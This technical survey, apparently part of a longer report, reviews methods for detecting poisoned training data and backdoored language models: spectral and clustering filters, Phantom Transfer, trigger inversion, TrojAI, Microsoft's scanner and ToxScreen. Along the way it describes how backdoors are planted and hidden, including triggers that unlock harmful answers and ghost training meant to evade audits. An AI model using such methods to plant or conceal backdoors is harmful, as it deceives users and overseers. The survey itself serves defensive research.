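A classifier trained on poisoned data learns to use the trigger as a strong clue to the label, so triggered examples can produce unusual activations (the values the network computes internally) even when they look normal to a person. Two methods from 2018 use these activations to find poisoned examples.

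Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Take all examples with the same label and record the activations R(x) of each example x at a late layer.
3. Calculate the average activations R̄ and subtract them from each R(x).
4. Find v, the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction: score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
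6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the defender thinks could be poisoned.
7. Do the same for every other label and train a new classifier on what is left.

If the poisoned examples lie far enough from the clean ones, the direction of greatest variation runs roughly from one group to the other, and the poison gets the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that a threshold on this direction separates the groups almost completely if

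> ‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the μs are the average activations of the two groups, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group and ε is the poisoned share. When poison makes up 10% of the examples, the averages have to be about 7.7σ apart. When it makes up 0.0005%, they have to be about 1,100σ apart. The method may still work when the condition doesn't hold, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

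Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with 5,000 training images per label. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label, and the method usually left ten or fewer. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but even then the backdoor stopped working. The retrained classifier mislabelled 2.0% of triggered images as the attacker intended, compared with 1.2% for a classifier trained without poisoned images.

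Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also train a classifier and sort its last hidden layer activations by label. They compress the activations to ten numbers per example, then split each label's examples into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

The algorithm always produces two groups, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. The test that worked best trains a new classifier without the suspicious group and checks how it labels that group. For handwritten digits, the new classifier labeled at least 90% of the removed poison as the digit actually shown. A test that needs less computation compares the sizes of the groups. Clean examples usually split about evenly, and at worst 70 to 30, while poison tends to form a clearly smaller group. A third test uses the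 silhouette score, which measures how well two groups describe the data.

Chen and colleagues found nearly all the poisoned examples in datasets of handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, with almost no false alarms. But in these tests, poisoned examples made up at least 10% of the data with the affected label, a far larger share than anyone could plant in a web corpus.

### How these methods fare now

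Neither method is completely reliable, even on images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a test on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison in which clustering found none of the poison and spectral scores were barely better than chance. The paper links the clustering failure to a fixed cutoff for how small a suspicious group must be, but does not explain the weak spectral scores.

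Screening data for text generation is harder because there are no labels to sort by and clean answers vary widely. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced some of the secure code in a training set with insecure code that did the same job, without any trigger. Neither 2018 method reliably separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones in three small models. A scanner for known insecure patterns also missed some of the poison and flagged safe code. Furukawa and Oprea tried three newer anomaly detectors on their maths data, and in most settings these found nothing. The best one found 39% of the poison, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

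Results are much better for more conspicuous poison. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate the gradient for each fine-tuning example. They split part of the gradient into its 16 strongest directions and calculate the share p of the total strength that each direction accounts for. The score is the entropy

> −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

which is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expect poison to score higher, because it has to teach the link between trigger and payload as well as the normal task.

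The GradSentry filter found all the poison in 16 combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, and none of the backdoors worked after filtering. Judging from its published scores, it also flagged about 8–10% of the clean examples in one of the datasets. On that dataset, a clustering method called GraCeFul flagged practically no clean examples but missed about 11% of the poison. The backdoors still failed, so a filter doesn't always have to catch all the poison. However, all the attacks used the same payload, a fixed invitation to click a link, and poisoned 10% of the data. Zhao and colleagues warn that clustering can fail when poison is too rare to form a cluster, or so common that it forms the larger cluster.

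### The base-rate problem

Suppose a developer has a corpus of 200 million documents, of which 1,000 are poisoned. A filter catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. It then flags

> 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 199,999,000 ≈ 2,000,900 documents

Only 900 of the flagged documents are poisoned, or about one in 2,200. Checking each flagged document for one minute would take about 33,000 hours, or nearly 20 years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers would also see poison so rarely that they would probably overlook some of it. If they passed half of the 900 as clean, 550 poisoned documents would stay in the corpus, including the 100 that the filter missed.

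Discarding everything the filter flags without looking at it is more practical. This removes 1% of the corpus, which is probably an acceptable loss unless the false alarms are concentrated in something valuable, such as a small language or medical texts. The 100 remaining poisoned documents would be too few to install Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

But the attacker can plant more:

| Planted | Caught | Left in the corpus | Total flagged |
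|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 2,000,890 |
| 2,500 | 2,250 | 250 | 2,002,225 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2,008,900 |

The filter helps by forcing an attacker to use ten times as much poison, but it doesn't limit how much the attacker can add. The developer would not notice the larger attack, because it increases the number of flagged documents by only 0.4%.

Requiring two filters to agree would make human review feasible. If both had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently, they would jointly flag about 20,000 clean documents and 810 poisoned ones, but 190 poisoned documents would get through. In practice, two filters often make the same mistakes, and the 90% catch rate no longer applies when an attacker can run a public filter, because the attacker will only plant text that passes it.

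### Subliminal learning

Filters also rely on the text containing some visible sign of the poison. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an exception they called subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that never mentions it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which a teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains more than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers that it is the cat, although it has never seen the teacher's instruction.

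Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, when teacher and student were based on the same model. According to Draganov and colleagues, it almost disappeared when Qwen learned from data generated by GPT-4o. This suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same weights, known as a shared initialisation. One proposed explanation is that tokens are entangled, so that making "cat" more probable also makes certain numbers slightly more probable. A student with the same weights that learns to produce those numbers also becomes more likely to produce "cat". In a model with different weights, those numbers would have no special connection with cats.

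Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even with a shared starting point. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small addition to the weights, but only if the addition was neither too small nor too large. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions placed before the conversation. In one setting, a student trained on data from a teacher model that favored wolves named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Nief and colleagues could not examine the OpenAI models in the same way because OpenAI does not publish details of its fine-tuning procedure.

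### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning would be of little use to most attackers if they had to match the student's starting weights. In a paper that appeared in February 2026 and has since been revised, Draganov and colleagues report a related attack that doesn't require this. They used a model's answers to ordinary instructions instead of numbers. The model had a hidden preference, and they removed visible references to the subject of that preference from its answers.

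The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, and nearly all of them picked up the preferences, whichever of the two teacher models had written the data. Three other students picked them up to very different degrees. For Reagan, the success rate was 96% in Qwen3-14B but 6% in Gemma-4-12B.

The table shows, for each of the 11 defences, how often GPT-4.1 mini still named the target when asked for its favourite leader, religion or similar. Students trained on clean data almost never named it. An "informed" defence relied on detailed knowledge of the attack or access to matching data, which a real defender would hardly ever have.

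| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Model judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
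| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE (a refined spectral method) | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation Forest (an outlier detector) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison, informed | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure is based on only about 50 questions, so differences of ten points mean little. In this table, paraphrasing cuts the average success rate from about 60% to 33%, although Draganov and colleagues describe its effect as marginal. The classifier trained on actual poison stopped one of the four attacks.

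The word-frequency tests and judges flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about as many as they would flag in clean data. The judges flagged so few partly because the attack had already discarded every example that a similar judge had flagged, but a real attacker could do the same.

Adding clean data weakens this attack, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. The main datasets were 100% poisoned. This makes the attack unrealistic for someone who can contribute only a few examples, but a supplier who provides an entire fine-tuning set could realistically carry it out, as could someone who has tampered with the model that generates the set.

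Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoored version, in which they poisoned half of 50,000 examples. The models favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan, and neither an informed judge nor paraphrasing prevented this. Audits after training partly succeeded. When the auditors asked models with the ordinary, untriggered preference about their favourite things, a judge noticed something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. Automated conversations designed to expose bad behaviour barely distinguished these models from the unpoisoned one. Direct questions and prompts that began the model's answer for it worked much less well on the backdoored models.

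The experiments cover only preferences planted by supervised fine-tuning with short answers, so they don't show that the same method could teach a model to steal data or write insecure code. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything. They don't yet know what carries the preference, but suspect that different models learn similar associations from their pretraining text.

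The result means that defenders can't trust a dataset just because its examples look clean. It also matters which model wrote the examples and who controlled that model. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on the dataset as a whole and audits of the finished model. Mixing data from several independent suppliers would probably also help, since the effect depends on the share of the data that is poisoned.

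### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

If somebody discovers a backdoor after training, the developer will want to know which documents caused it. A text search may be enough if the trigger is a rare string, but if the trigger is a topic, most of the search results will be harmless. Poison like that in *Phantom Transfer* contains no distinctive phrase to search for.

Data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular output. The most direct method is to leave out one document, train the model again and compare, but nobody can do this 200 million times. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from gradients:

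> influence ≈ (gradient of the behaviour) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the document)

Here H describes how the loss curves around the trained model's weights. A document is suspicious if training on it would push the model towards the behaviour in question.

Tran and colleagues noted in 2018 that influence functions do not directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no unusual errors on normal test examples. This is less of an obstacle once somebody has found the trigger, since the developer can then use a triggered output as the behaviour to explain. In principle, influence functions could even find poison like that in *Winter Soldier*, which chose its texts based on their gradients.

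Attribution is slow on large datasets. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per short example to calculate and analyse the gradient of a single layer in a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 200 million documents would take between 46 and 116 days on the same hardware. A large developer could divide the work among many machines, but would still face the base-rate problem. Even if all the poison were among the top 0.1% of scores, the developer would have 200,000 documents to check.

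The scores are also only estimates. Gradients calculated on the finished model may differ from those at the time it learned from a document, and when the model can learn the same thing from hundreds of documents, removing any one of them may change almost nothing. To confirm a suspicion, the developer has to remove a whole group of documents and train again, which is too expensive for pretraining but often affordable for fine-tuning. For example, a developer with provenance records for eight suppliers could run the fine-tuning eight times, leaving out a different supplier's data each time, and see in which run the behaviour disappears. If two suppliers had delivered the same poison, though, removing either one's data alone might not make the behaviour disappear.

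## Searching a finished model for an unknown trigger

A company that downloads a model can inspect its weights and run it as often as it likes, but usually has no training data to screen. It also has no copy of the model trained the same way without the poisoned data to show what normal behaviour looks like. If the model has a backdoor, the company has to find it without knowing the trigger or the payload.

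### Working backwards in classifiers

Trigger inversion starts from a suspicious output and works backwards to an input that causes it. *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper on image classifiers, made the method well known. For each label the classifier can give, the defender looks for a small pattern that makes the classifier choose that label whatever image the pattern is added to. The search repeatedly adjusts the pattern's pixels to reduce

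> loss for the chosen label on images with the pattern + λ × size of the pattern

where λ controls how strongly the search favours small patterns. For most labels, the pattern has to be large, because it must override everything else in the image. If an attacker has taught the classifier that a sticker means "speed limit", a pattern the size of the sticker is enough. A label with an unusually small pattern is therefore a sign of a backdoor.

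A classifier with ten labels needs ten searches, which is practical, but the computation grows with the number of labels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version called K-Arm, which cuts scanning time by 62–99%. It keeps switching to whichever label looks most promising, based on how small the pattern is and how quickly it is shrinking. The speed of shrinking matters because the planted label's pattern isn't always the smallest early on. In one model, it was still larger than those of many other labels after several rounds.

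A model can also respond to small trigger-like patterns that no attacker planted. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, so a patch of grass works like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these patterns natural trojans. They cause false alarms in trigger searches, but an attacker who finds one can exploit it like a planted trigger.

### TrojAI's results

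TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It began in 2020 and paid several teams to build backdoor detectors. In each round, testers trained a set of clean and backdoored models and kept some of them hidden, and the teams' detectors had to distinguish the clean models from the backdoored ones. The rounds moved from image classifiers to text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally language models.

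The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Reese and colleagues list trigger inversion results for 17 rounds. In most of the image and text rounds, the best team scored between 0.91 and 0.96. The best score was lowest, at 0.71, for models that recognise malicious network traffic. The list probably overstates how well the method works, since they say it reached acceptable scores in only "more than half" of all rounds.

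Other TrojAI detectors looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. They were fast, and worked best on small models when the defender had many known clean and backdoored models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. A detector built for one kind of model also took a lot of work to adapt to another.

### Too many possible triggers

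For language models, the search is much larger. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. For a trigger of five tokens, the number of possibilities is

> 32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

Gradients also help less with text than with images, because they only roughly predict the effect of swapping one whole token for another. The search also can't work back from a short list of labels, because the payload could be any text, or a general tendency such as writing insecure code.

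The Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in 2023, made the task easier by telling participants the payloads. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition from a participating team's perspective. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to contain 1,000 triggers each, ten for each of 100 payloads. They revealed the triggers for 20 payloads as training material, and participants had to find the triggers for the other 80, using at most two days on a high-end graphics processor.

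The organisers scored each entry in two ways. One score measured how well the submitted inputs made the model produce the payload. The other, recall, measured how closely they resembled the planted triggers. For each payload,

> recall = average over the real triggers of the similarity to the closest submitted trigger

where the similarity, from 0 to 1, depends on how many words and short phrases two texts share.

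Producing the payloads was easy. Most participants scored close to 1, some with simple methods that didn't use the model's internal values, and the winners scored 0.987. But the winners' recall of the real triggers was only 0.167. Maloyan and colleagues calculate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17, because short texts share some words by accident. The winners had therefore recovered practically none of the real triggers, even though their inputs produced the payloads almost every time.

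The reason is that each payload has many unintended triggers that work at least as well as the planted one, so a search for the most effective input may end at one of those instead. In the development models, Maloyan and colleagues could easily improve on the planted triggers by changing a few tokens. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models and partly succeeded. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), also based on taking part in the competition, suggests that the gap between the two scores widens with model size, but this is untested.

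One team noticed that searching for one payload's trigger was much faster when the search started from another payload's planted trigger, even when the two triggers had nothing obvious in common. Planted triggers may therefore share some internal feature that ordinary inputs lack. This method is of little use to a defender who has not yet found any of the planted triggers.

A defender who only wants to know whether the model can be made to produce a payload can use any input that works, not just the real trigger. But almost any language model will produce almost any text if somebody optimises the input hard enough, so a working input doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a later competition for models that write code, in which the organisers kept both scores and again told participants the payloads.

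### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, the detector built by the team that won TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on a side effect of next-token training. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger has also learned that each word of the sentence follows the one before. If the defender starts an answer with the payload's first word, the model tends to complete the rest, even without the trigger.

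BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer to a set of ordinary prompts. It then follows the most probable continuations and checks whether one stays very probable for all the prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it needs 32,000 starting points rather than 10²² combinations.

Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for five trigger inversion methods adapted to the same task. In TrojAI's language-model round it scored a perfect 1.00. Another team also reached 1.00 by having each model generate text and looking for passages it seemed to have memorised. For two neighbouring pieces of text x and y, the score was

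> P(x, y) × log [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

which is high when the model considers the two pieces far more probable together than their separate probabilities would suggest. A trigger and its payload fit that description.

Despite these perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models "an unsolved security challenge" and consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The scores do not contradict this, because the test was easy in important ways. Every trigger and payload was a fixed string, and each trigger in a backdoored model had to work more than 95% of the time. BAIT has nothing to find if the payload is insecure code that differs with every request. The test also excluded backdoors that work on only one attempt in a hundred, as some that survive post-training do.

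### Microsoft's scanner step by step

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, published a scanner in February 2026 that looks for the trigger without knowing the payload. It reduces the number of candidates by using the model's memory. Language models retain some of their training text, and poisoned examples seem to stick particularly well, so the trigger may appear in text that the model can repeat. The scanner works as follows:

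1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this 510 times with different settings for how randomly the model chooses its tokens.
2. Remove standard text and duplicates, group the outputs that resemble each other, and take the largest group. Keep the short fragments that occur in at least a third of its members, and join overlapping fragments together.
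3. Cut the result into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculate a loss that should be low for a real trigger.
4. Take the ten sequences with the lowest loss, and test whether any of them strongly changes the model's answers.

The loss in step 3 combines three signals. One concerns attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger attend mostly to each other, while the tokens of the prompt hardly attend to the trigger at all. The model seems to process the trigger largely on its own. If the candidate takes up the first X positions of an input with N tokens,

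> L_attention = β × 1 / ((N − X) × X) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

where i runs over the prompt's positions (X + 1 to N), j runs over the candidate's positions (1 to X), and β is a weight, set to 1. Āᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i pays to token j, averaged over the attention heads in the chosen layers. The formula is simply the average attention that the prompt pays to the candidate. For a candidate of two tokens and a prompt of three, it averages six numbers. It doesn't need to measure how much the trigger's tokens attend to each other, because tokens at the start of an input have almost nothing else to attend to.

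Another signal is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output almost certain, so the entropy falls. The scanner averages the entropy over the first tokens of the answer and adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

The remaining signal is divergence from normal behaviour. The scanner first records the answer b₁ to b_S that the model gives without the candidate. Then it calculates

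> L_divergence = (1 / (S × log |V|)) × Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and pₜ(bₜ) is the probability that the model, with the candidate in place, still gives to the t-th token of its usual answer. If the usual answer has become very improbable, the logarithms are strongly negative and the loss is low.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They downloaded two from a public repository and trained the other 45 with several fine-tuning methods. Forty-one of the models repeated a hostile phrase when triggered, and the other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

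| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

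The search succeeded on 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase models and five of the six insecure-code models. In two of the five fixed-phrase models it missed, the trigger was not among the candidates. In the other three, pieces of the payload ranked above the trigger. Like the trigger, the payload appears in the leaked text, and putting part of it in front of a prompt strongly affects the model.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample this small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%, by the same calculation as for a backdoor that never appears in n attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues want to scan public repositories, where even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms for every million clean models. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold, with a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor. The clean models were tested only for fixed payloads, so the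 false-alarm rate when scanning for insecure code is unknown.

BAIT did worse on the same backdoored models than in its reported results, detecting 43% of the Qwen models, 77% of the Llama and 92% of the Phi. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so the calculation may have included other models. BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours on Gemma. It often returned harmless strings that scored higher than the real payload, and needed another language model to pick out the suspicious strings.

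Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method requires no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the search for leaked text but only partly true of the rest. They gave entropy the most weight when looking for the fixed phrase and attention the most when looking for insecure code. The final test in step 4 also depends on the payload. For the fixed phrase, it checks whether answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike, and for code, whether the share of vulnerable programs at least doubles. A defender who doesn't know what payload to expect would have to run every version of the test, and would still miss any payload without one.

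The way the backdoors were planted probably also made them easy to find. Half of the examples in each fine-tuning set contained the trigger, and training continued until the model stopped improving. Between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and payload. Poisoning 250 documents in a pretraining corpus of billions would leave a much weaker trace, and the scanner has not been tested on a model poisoned that way.

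### Inexact triggers

A fragment of the trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger. The length of fragment required varies between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, three or more tokens of the five-token trigger usually worked, while the Phi models were harder to set off with fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear connection between this variation and model size or fine-tuning method.

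Some of the reconstructed triggers looked almost nothing like the original. In two Llama models, the best candidate shared little more than a punctuation mark with the real trigger, yet it produced the payload every time. In one of the models with insecure code, the scanner found a code fragment that was unrelated to the year but had a similar effect. A defender who only has to decide whether to reject the model can treat these results as successes. These triggers would be less useful for working out what the attacker was aiming at, or for searching old logs for signs that anyone had used the backdoor.

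Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further on near misses so that it responds only to the exact trigger. They limit their claims to fixed triggers, excluding those that vary or depend on context. The file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents would be a hard case.

### Eight hundred poisoned models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test in *ToxScreen*. They fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and trained a matching clean model for each configuration. Poisoned data made up 10% of the fine-tuning data in most cases, and 1% or 5% in the rest.

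The triggers fall into five families. In the first, the trigger is a single common abbreviation, and in the second it is a phrase that gives the year. In the third, the training data refers to Joe Biden in various ways but never by his plain name, which is used in the test. In the fourth, the trigger is a writing style, youth slang. In the fifth, it is a subject, and the model turns negative whenever the conversation is about a certain businessman.

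There are also four payloads, and not every model learned them. The table shows how often the strongest backdoor in each group worked, with the rate for the same model without the trigger in brackets:

| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Labels harmful requests as safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
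| Answers in a negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Is negative about one person | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

In these results, model size explains little about how easily a model can be backdoored. The 8-billion-parameter model was the easiest to make comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but the hardest to turn into a bad safety classifier. A search can't be expected to find a trigger that barely works, such as the one for a negative tone at 7 billion parameters.

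Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model. In their simplest method, a token look-up, they added each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 test prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often that behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

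This result is limited because the researchers had put the planted trigger in the pool of candidates themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The look-up therefore shows that a working trigger usually stands out when tried in the right place, but not that a defender would have thought to try it.

For a trigger of one token, this hardly matters, because a defender can try the whole vocabulary. With the pool used here, that takes

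> 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million trials

But for a trigger of two tokens, there are

> 24,000 × 24,000 = 576 million candidates

or 86.4 billion trials with 150 prompts each. If a defender could run 1,000 trials a second, single tokens would take an hour and pairs 1,000 days. Inexact triggers offer a way round this when one token of a longer trigger already has some effect, as it did in the smallest model that Microsoft's team tested. A writing style has no individual token to find.

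Some of the 14 first-place rankings also mean very little, because random tokens often had the same effect as the trigger. In one safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens already made the model label harmful requests as safe. In a Llama model that had learned to answer harmful requests, the typical random token worked on 53% of prompts. In other cases, such tokens outranked the trigger, which came 23rd in one case and 345th in another.

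Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that use gradients to build a trigger from scratch. They report that none recovered a planted trigger, but give no detailed figures. One method adjusts five tokens at the end of a prompt until the model starts its answer in a compliant way. All three methods instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's refusals but were not planted. Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge likewise found inputs that worked but were not the planted ones.

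### Separating backdoors from jailbreaks

A defender who has found a working input therefore still has to decide whether it is a backdoor or a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues propose a test based on curvature, meaning how the model's sensitivity to its weights changes with its input. For a backdoor that stops refusals, the test starts with a number that shows how strongly the model is inclined to refuse:

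> B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers, x for the input, h for the model's internal state and d for the direction in which that state moves when the model refuses. The next step is a table of second derivatives,

> M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. The largest factor by which M can stretch any input change is called σ₁. On a request that the model refuses, σ₁ is large, because the weights responsible for refusal are at work and react to the details of the input. Hughes and colleagues expect a trigger to route the computation around those weights, so that σ₁ falls. For a candidate c, they calculate

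> ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A jailbreak may also produce a harmful answer, but it tends to leave ρ closer to 1. The researchers filtered the candidates that worked on at least 30% of prompts, keeping only those with a ρ of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

The threshold is 0.70 in the description of the method but 0.80 in the results, and a threshold chosen after seeing the data may work less well on new models. Curvature can also only sort candidates that the defender already has, so it doesn't shorten the search for a two-token trigger.

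If a model is easy to jailbreak in general, that may be a warning sign. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender would refuse to deploy a model that answers 23% or 45% of harmful requests without any trigger. That seems right, but careless fine-tuning might have the same effect, so such rates are a reason to reject the model as unsafe but not evidence of poisoning.

### Triggers that spread to related subjects

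Backdoors based on meaning were easier to find by accident than their training data would suggest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden, in up to 97% of cases. These names lowered σ₁ to between 14% and 22% of its normal value, so the curvature test would have flagged them too. The model had apparently learned a trigger condition like "prominent American politician".

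This spill-over helps a defender, who can try one or two well-known members of each category instead of guessing the exact person. But there are many categories, and the defender still has to know what behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues worry less about their own triggers than about triggers that depend on the model recognising its situation. Such triggers may be impossible to express in a few tokens.

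### Side effects and pruning

Poisoning also changed some ordinary benchmark scores. Average scores stayed within about 2.5% of those of the matching clean models, but the difference reached 10% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Models that had learned to answer harmful requests scored lower than the matching clean models, and models with a planted negative tone scored higher. Hughes and colleagues suggest using this test to detect tampering. However, they measured each difference against a matching clean model, which the defender doesn't have.

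An attacker may also try to reduce such traces. In a variant called ghost training, Hughes and colleagues penalised the poisoned model whenever its internal state or output on clean prompts differed from the original model's. The negative-tone backdoor still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the procedure ruined. For harmful requests, the penalty mostly prevented the backdoor from forming, and success fell from 39% under normal training to about 9%. These success rates do not measure whether a detector would have missed the backdoor.

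Pruning might make the search unnecessary if backdoors occupy a smaller part of the network than general ability does. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this with harmful requests. Removing half the attention heads cut the backdoor's average success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLPs, the other main component of the layers, cut it to 7%. In both cases, the models kept about 75% of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Deleting half the individual weights reduced the success rate further, to about 2%, but the MMLU score fell to 0.30, slightly better than the 0.25 that guessing would give.

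The negative-tone backdoor was harder to remove. Pruning half of the heads or MLPs lowered its success rate from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU fell from 0.58 to 0.44. With 90% of the network pruned, general knowledge fell to chance level, but the share of answers that a judging model classed as strongly negative rose to between 61% and 81%. The backdoor may have survived after the model's other abilities were lost, or the judging model may have misclassified the damaged model's output as negative.

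## Reading internal signals, auditing behaviour, and the limits of proof

A defender who can't find a trigger may still recognise a triggered prompt when it arrives by looking at the model's internal activity. Another option is to question the model until its hidden behaviour appears. Both methods have found behaviour that researchers planted, but a failure to find anything is harder to interpret.

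### Probing the model's activity

A linear probe is a direction in a model's activations (several thousand numbers per token at each layer) that separates two kinds of input. A simple one takes four steps:

1. Run two sets of texts, A and B, through the model and record the activations h of each text's last token at one layer.
2. Average the activations of each set and subtract: u = average over A − average over B.
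3. Score any new input x by how far its activations lie along that direction: score(x) = u · h(x).
4. Flag x if its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for A and (1, 1) for B. Then u = (2, 0), and a new input with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5, while one with (0.5, 4) scores 1. The second number has no effect on the score because its average is the same for A and B.

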